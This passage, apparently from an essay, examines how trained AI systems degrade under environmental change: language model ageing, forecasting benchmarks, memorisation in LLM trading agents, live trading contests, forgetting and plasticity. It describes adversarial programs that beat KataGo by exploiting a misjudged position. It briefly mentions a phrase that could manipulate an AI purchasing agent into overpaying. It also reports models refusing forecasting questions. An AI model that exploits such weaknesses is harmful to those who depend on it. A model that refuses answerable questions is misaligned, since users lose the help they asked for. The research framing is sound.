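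Developers can also train a system in a wider range of situations, so that fewer are new to it. Suppose the forecasting agent had trained equally on events with a rate of 70% and events with a rate of 50%. If it couldn't tell them apart, its best forecast would be 60%, with an expected squared error of 0.22 in the first environment and 0.26 in the second. An agent trained only in the first environment would do slightly better there, at 0.21, but worse in the second, at 0.29. If the agent trained on both learned to recognise which environment it was in, it could score 0.21 and 0.25, and the broader training would not reduce its accuracy in either.

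Both versions cover only environments used in training. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) give a reason efficiency might extend to other environments. They prove that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of shifts in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, a description of what causes what in that environment.

A barometer shows why causes matter. Low air pressure brings rain and also lowers the barometer's reading, so a system can forecast rain from the reading. If somebody recalibrates the barometer to read ten units too high, a system that has learned only the correlation will forecast too little rain. A system that has a model of how pressure affects both the reading and rain, and is given the details of the recalibration, can subtract the ten units, even if its training included no recalibrated barometers.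 Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate enough causal model is sufficient to find good decisions after such a shift.

The theorems apply only under restrictive conditions. The agent's decisions can't affect the environment that determines its score, which rules out a trader whose orders move the price. The agent's goal must stay the same, and for each shift it must be able to choose well given what has changed. Most importantly, the proof assumes an agent that already copes with a very wide range of shifts and derives what that agent must know. It doesn't establish that varied training will produce such an agent.

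Training on one kind of variety may not help with another. Wibowo and colleagues found that no method they compared was best under every kind of shift. None of the studies they selected tested a change in how the agent observes its environment or in how engineers implement its policy. They therefore recommend that anyone who calls a system robust specify what it is robust to. They also measure the immediate drop in performance after a shift separately from the later recovery, and they count learning from context as recovery even when the weights are fixed. Both measurements matter to the argument from markets, because a system may lose its efficiency and regain it without retraining, or may never lose it.

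### Who corrects the error

A trader who buys an underpriced share for profit helps correct its price, but noticing that a model gives the wrong answer about a new law does not change the model.

Yudkowsky makes the same point about corporations. A company may keep a bad chief executive for years while many investors know he should be replaced, and its share price rises on the day he leaves. Investors can trade on what they expect the company to do, but this doesn't let them profit from changing what it does, so the error persists. A model's known errors can persist for the same reason.

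A user can put the text of the new law into the model's context, which may correct the answer in that conversation, but other users will still get the old answer. Exploiting an error may not remove it either. If a seller discovers a phrase that makes an AI purchasing agent overpay, he can keep using it until the agent's owner notices the losses. His gains give the owner a reason to act, but they don't directly change the agent's behaviour the way a purchase changes a price.

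Customers subject whole models to a kind of market selection. If one company's model handles a new tax code badly and a rival's handles it well, customers can switch, and the rival gains revenue as a successful trading strategy gains capital. This selection happens while the models are in use and requires no retraining. But it works only if customers can tell which answers are right and at least one available model gives them. If all the models learned from similar data, they may share the same error, leaving customers with no better model to switch to.

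## What happens to trained AI systems when their environment changes

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a computer model that warned staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model was raising false alarms. Staff could see that the model was now wrong and in which direction, so it was no longer efficient relative to them.

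Few experiments on trained systems are this clear, because most of them only measure whether scores fall after a change. Scores can also fall because the new questions are harder for everybody, or because the system had already seen the answers to the old ones.

### Language models and ageing text

A language model learns from text written before a certain date, its training cutoff, and people then use it on text written later. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured how much this matters by training a separate small model on each year of web text, in collections that begin in 2013. They then tested every model on every year. If *L*(*s*, *t*) is the prediction error on text from year *t* of a model trained on year *s*, their measure is

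*L*(*s*, *t*) − *L*(*t*, *t*).

Subtracting the error of the model trained on the test year corrects for some years' text being harder to predict. The remaining error was smallest when the training and test years were adjacent, and it grew smoothly as they got further apart. It grew faster when models were tested on text from after their training year than on text from before it.

This is good evidence that training ties a model to its period, since the models had the same size and training budget. But part of the change in the text came from how the pages were collected, as well as from changes in the world. The sharpest yearly shift was in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive that supplied the pages, began to cover many more websites.

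Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, compared a model trained once on news from January 2012 with a model updated every month. On later news, the old model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, was about 30% higher than the updated model's. A 30% increase is equivalent to choosing among 26 equally likely words instead of 20.

Monthly updates need new data, so Madaan and colleagues also tried to keep models current without any. One method assumes that the weights will keep moving in the direction they moved last time. If they went from θₜ₋₁ to θₜ, the guess for the future is

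θₜ + α(θₜ − θₜ₋₁),

where α sets how far to go. Other methods averaged several past versions. None of them consistently did better than simply using the latest model, and the best α was sometimes negative, so a step backwards would have helped more than a step forwards.

An observer has the same difficulty knowing which way an ageing model's answers are wrong, but Thomas and colleagues found that it is possible to predict how often they will be wrong. Across 19 open models and 12 dated sets of questions, predictions based on last year's score had errors about a third smaller than predictions based on the average of all earlier years. But an observer who knows only that a model will get 70% of next year's questions right doesn't know which 30% of its answers to change.

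Scores can rise or fall with the date of the questions for reasons other than ageing. Thomas and colleagues also tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna, and both did worse on citations from more recent scientific papers and better on more recent news questions. All of these questions predate the end of Luna's training data in February 2026, since the papers end in 2025 and the news in 2020. Luna's scores therefore changed within the period it had trained on, probably because some years' questions were easier.

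### Recalling the past and forecasting the future

An earlier test shows how easily the two can be confused. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, used language models to generate about 31,500 questions from news articles published between 2020 and 2024. One question was which baseball player would go on the New York Mets' injured list before a game on 29 May 2024. From the start to the end of that period, the tested models' average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50%, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on questions with four choices.

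A model trained in 2025 could have read about the injury, but a model trained in 2023 has to forecast it. Even a perfect forecaster would do worse after its cutoff than before it, because nobody in 2023 knew who would be injured the following May. Some models also refused to answer, saying they couldn't predict the future. Dai and colleagues counted these refusals as mistakes, which pulled two of the models well below 50% on the true-or-false questions.

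To make the comparison with people who read the news fairer, Dai and colleagues gave some models up to five relevant newspaper articles, all published before the day that settled the question. Recent articles usually improved accuracy, and one model's refusals dropped from 14–28% of questions to 3–15%. But Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with articles from an archive that ended before its training data did than with no articles.

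Giving the models recent articles did not remove the downward trend. When they could read the article that contained the answer, accuracy approached 90%, but it still declined over time in most models. Dai and colleagues concluded that the models' representation of language was out of date, not just their knowledge of facts. Harder questions in later years could have caused some of this decline. But a person with the article could have corrected most of the remaining errors, so this small decline is better evidence of lost efficiency than the much larger fall in forecasting accuracy.

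### What further training recovers

Developers can also continue training an old model on new text. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this with six open models with one to eight billion parameters, using web pages collected after each model's cutoff. They tested the models on Dai and colleagues' questions and scored them by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't reward a model for always giving the most common answer.

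| Questions about events | Average change in score | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model's original cutoff | +0.027 | 5 of 6 |
| After the original cutoff | +0.043 | 5 of 6 |
| After the last new training page | +0.028 | 5 of 6 |

The middle row is what one would expect if the models had learned recent news. The last row is more surprising, because the new training data could not have included reports of those events. Further training must have improved something more general, such as the models' background knowledge of recent years or their skill at answering this kind of question. If so, that improvement probably also explains part of the gain in the middle row.

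The gains also varied widely between models. OLMo2-7B improved by 0.09 on events after its original cutoff, while Llama-3.2-1B got slightly worse. Öncel and colleagues didn't compare these models with ones trained from scratch on all the data, so their results show that further training helps but not how much of the loss it recovers.

### Opponents trained to win

A Go program's environment includes its opponents, which can change even though the rules of the board game don't. KataGo, the strongest program available to the public when researchers attacked it in 2022, had learned by playing against itself, so its training had prepared it for opponents that played much as it did.

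*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports how KataGo fared against a different kind of opponent, programs trained solely to beat it. Training them took less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. They won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at a setting where it plays far better than any human. The programs won because they had found a kind of position that KataGo misjudged. They were not good at Go in general, and they lost to amateurs.

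Human experts then learned the method and used it to consistently beat KataGo and several other superhuman programs. They could now predict a serious error by a program much stronger than they were, so it was no longer efficient relative to them. KataGo itself hadn't changed, and it presumably had the same weakness earlier, when its play looked efficient to everybody. Losing to the experts didn't remove the weakness.

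Somebody therefore had to repair the program, and that proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- They trained the program on positions that people had constructed to contain the weakness.
- They trained attackers and defenders against each other over many rounds.
- They changed the architecture of the neural network.

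Some of the defended programs could resist the attacks researchers already knew about, but none could resist a new attacker trained specifically against it. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the old one, so a person who understood the original weakness would have known roughly where to look for the next.

This fits poorly with the argument from markets that further selection in the new environment removes errors. Further training did remove errors, but only against the opponents it included. Tseng and colleagues also point out that Go should be an easy case, because it is a narrow game in which programs train against an opponent from the start.

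### Trading records that contain the answers

Language models that trade shares seem to offer the closest comparison with Lo's investors. Researchers usually test them on past prices, but a model trained in 2025 has training data that includes text about 2022. If it does well on 2022 prices and badly on 2026 prices, the reason may be that it already had information about 2022, not that its strategy has stopped working.

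Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested this by asking GPT-5.6 Luna how particular American shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 would mean it had put them in exactly the right order. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which was not clearly different from zero.

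Test data can also accidentally include information from the future. Suppose a company announces good results at 16:05, five minutes after trading stops, and its shares open higher the next morning. If a researcher matches news to prices by date, the simulated trader can use the announcement to buy at the 16:00 price, before the news was published. Wang tested a simple rule that bought on good news and sold short on bad. It made 0.32% a trade when news was matched by date, but lost 0.07% a trade when it could act only after publication.

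He then ran 91 trading simulations with six models, in a rising market, a falling market and a crash. None of the runs earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles would explain. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

A second study, *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026), looked at trades just before companies announced their earnings. Each agent, a program that uses a language model to decide on trades, made every decision twice from the same information, once with the company's name and the dates shown and once with them hidden. The table shows the result for an agent based on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose training data end in January 2025.

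| | 2020 and 2022, before the cutoff | 2026, after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Average return per announcement, with names | +0.33% | −0.26% |
| Advantage over the same agent without names | +0.30 points | −0.22 points |

Without the names, the agent earned only 0.01% per announcement even before its cutoff, so it had little skill to lose. The profit in the top row came from recalling how the announcements had turned out, not from a strategy that later stopped working. The market also became less favourable. Buying before every announcement made 0.71% per announcement in 2020 and lost 0.33% in 2026.

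Wang also gave GPT-5.6 Luna only a company's ticker symbol and the dates. It correctly guessed the direction of 59.2% of price moves before its cutoff and 53.3% after it. This fits the same explanation, but the evidence is weak. Only 137 announcements came after the cutoff, and the 5.9-point difference is about 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

Other work supports this conclusion. *Profit Mirage* (2025) introduced a benchmark for leaked information in financial agents, and Wang cites its finding that the agents' profits vanish after the training cutoff. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that most agents did no better than buying and holding shares on StockBench, which uses prices from March to July 2025. Many published results can't be checked this way. Of the 80 trading studies that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only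 50 reported splitting their data chronologically.

An observer could predict some of these agents' trades very well, but it isn't clear that their errors were predictable. After bad news, one version of the Gemini-based agent judged 368 of 385 falls in price to be larger than the news justified, and it bought almost every time. Its judgement didn't help it tell good purchases from bad ones. But an observer couldn't have counted on profiting from the opposite trades, since buying after all such falls did slightly better over the next 20 days than the average of the shares in the study. Before earnings announcements, a simple statistical model given the same numbers did at least as well as the agents, but any advantage it had wasn't significant.

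### Live trading contests

In a live contest nobody can know the outcome beforehand. Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1, gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for a little over two weeks in the autumn of 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances:

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
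| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Together the six lost about 30% of their money. (Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts the loss of OpenAI's model at 63%, slightly more than the 59% implied by ForkLog's figure.)

The next season moved to American technology shares, with eight models and four sets of instructions. According to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, the models lost about a third of their capital and made a profit in only six of 32 results. According to the organiser's announcement, which appears in ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*, Grok 4.20 made a profit under all four sets of instructions and gained 12% on average. If so, the other seven models made a profit in only two of their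 28 results.

Grok's record is stronger evidence than one lucky result, but the four contests weren't independent because they ran over the same two weeks. By Farmer's formula, two weeks is also far too short to tell even an excellent strategy from luck. Business Standard also cites a count of 11 trading contests for AI models. Each had at least one profitable model, which is expected if many models trade and some are lucky, but the median model made money in only two.

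The models in the contests made one error that a person could have predicted. Under the same instructions, Grok placed 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen placed 1,418. Nof1's founder said that the models traded too often and chose the wrong sizes for their positions. Since every trade costs money, an observer could have advised most of them to trade less. They were therefore inefficient relative to that observer, but this doesn't show that they lost efficiency when conditions changed, because nobody has shown that they traded efficiently before.

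### Success after the cutoff without retraining

Dai and colleagues' results contradict the view that efficiency is strictly local, which implies that a model with fixed weights would be of little use in a world it hadn't trained on. The table shows the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions when they had no articles to consult. Guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Training data end | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
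|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50.4% | 44.4% | 41.5% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6% | 66.8% | 56.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 77.7% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 61.8% |

GPT-3.5 lost some accuracy after 2021 but then levelled off, and was still well above chance about three years after its training cutoff. In 2024, GPT-4 also chose the right answer about twice as often as random guessing would. These models are old, and the result concerns how long knowledge lasts rather than how well current systems forecast.

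Some of the success may come from easy multiple-choice questions. A language model wrote the three wrong answers to each, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that these may be less plausible than the correct one. Someone who hasn't seen recent news can also rule out a phone price ten times higher than last year's. The true-or-false questions have no wrong options to rule out, and on those GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored only about 56% and 57% in 2024.

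The table also shows Claude's accuracy falling by about eight points between 2021 and 2023, although its training data covered that whole period. Dai and colleagues suggest that the most recent events are under-represented in training data. If that is right, a model's knowledge becomes sparser before its cutoff, so the cutoff isn't a sharp boundary between a familiar environment and an unfamiliar one.

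Stronger evidence comes from tasks whose rules don't change. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on questions that a language model had written from scientific papers published over 26 months. The models' accuracy did not fall on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. The study also used programming problems from LiveCodeBench, on which other researchers had found a clear fall in accuracy after the cutoff. The fall disappeared when a language model reworded the problems without changing their solutions.

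The models may have memorised the wording of problems from before the cutoff, which would have raised their scores on those problems and made a steady ability appear to decline. Or the rewording may have made recent problems easier, for instance by using more familiar language. In either case, the models need not have become worse at programming.

Programming is a general skill, like adding up invoices, so a model that has learned it rather than memorised solutions does not need retraining. Predicting who will be on the Mets' injured list, however, requires current information. How closely a model's competence is tied to the environment it was trained in therefore depends on the task, and a single figure for how fast models age would combine lasting skills with facts that go out of date.

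An observer can't predict that a model will get a programming problem wrong merely because the problem is new, but he can often predict that it will be wrong or ignorant about recent events. He can also remedy this by giving the model the news. An error that disappears when the model has the same information as the observer is weak evidence that the model's reasoning depends on its old environment.

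### What retraining can erase

Training a network on new material can overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Öncel and colleagues found little of it overall. Average scores on thirteen general tests stayed within 0.01 of their original level for every model, and most models improved on older news. But many individual answers changed, which the averages don't show. The next table covers true-or-false questions about events before each model's original cutoff.

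| Model | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 26.0% | 9.3% | +16.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3% | 10.4% | +3.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 8.5% | −0.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7% | 10.2% | −2.5 points |

Llama-3.1-8B's result in the last column hardly changed, but one in six of its answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

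A model can get a question right before retraining and wrong afterwards without having forgotten anything, because the first answer may have been a lucky guess. Suppose it guesses on 40% of the questions, with a 50% chance of being right on each, and guesses afresh on the same questions after retraining. On average, 10% of all its answers will go from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, even if it has learned and forgotten nothing. An observer who still has the old version can see where the two versions disagree, but can't tell from the disagreement alone which is right.

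Öncel and colleagues attribute the lack of serious forgetting mainly to their data. Only about 30–40% of the web addresses in each new collection were new to the archive. The archive had visited the rest before, so the models trained on old material along with the new. Developers who train only on new material may see more forgetting.

Choosing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also involves a compromise, because the best rate for absorbing news differed by about a factor of ten from the best rate for general ability. A later stage of training on which of two answers people prefer partly undid the gains in Llama-3.1-8B but increased them in OLMo2-7B.

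### When a network stops learning

A network that has trained for a long time may also become worse at learning anything new. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes one experiment in which a network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as two species of animal, then another pair, and so on for thousands of pairs. Its accuracy was 89% on an early pair but 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model's. The later pairs were no harder, but training had changed the network so that it learned less well than a new one would.

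Plasticity is the ability to keep learning. Losing it is different from forgetting, since a network could remember every earlier pair and still fail to learn the next. Loss of plasticity also limits the comparison between retraining and selection in markets. In the betting market, B's bets worked as well as ever once he had money, but training works less well in a network that has lost plasticity.

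Dohare and colleagues kept their networks learning by repeatedly resetting a small number of little-used units to random values during training. The reset units resemble new traders arriving in a market, because they give the network something new to learn with.

Researchers have since proposed several other remedies:

- Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, stored past examples and processed them with a transformer. The loss disappeared in several kinds of task, and they conjecture that learning from context was the reason.
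- Razavi Rohani, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection*, let each unit adjust how strongly it bends its input, because purely linear networks tend to keep their ability to learn.
- *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reduced the loss by turning each sudden change of task into a series of small steps.

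The last of these also questions how often the problem arises in practice, since most earlier experiments switched tasks abruptly, while many real environments change gradually. Some real changes are abrupt, however. For example, a new tax law takes effect on a particular day, and a model that handles tax returns needs to follow it from then on.

It is also uncertain how much this affects large language models, which developers update far fewer than 2,000 times. Öncel and colleagues found that models with more original training for their size tended to gain less from new text. That would fit a loss of plasticity, but the correlation was only −0.63 across six models, and Llama-3.1-8B didn't fit the pattern. The models also came from three families that differed in design and data.

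A developer can check whether a network has lost plasticity by training a new one on the same data. If the new network does better, its answers show where the old one is likely to be wrong, so the old one is inefficient relative to anybody who has both. The developer can then replace the old network. Training a new network costs little when it is small, but for the largest language models it means paying again for the original training, which further training was supposed to avoid.
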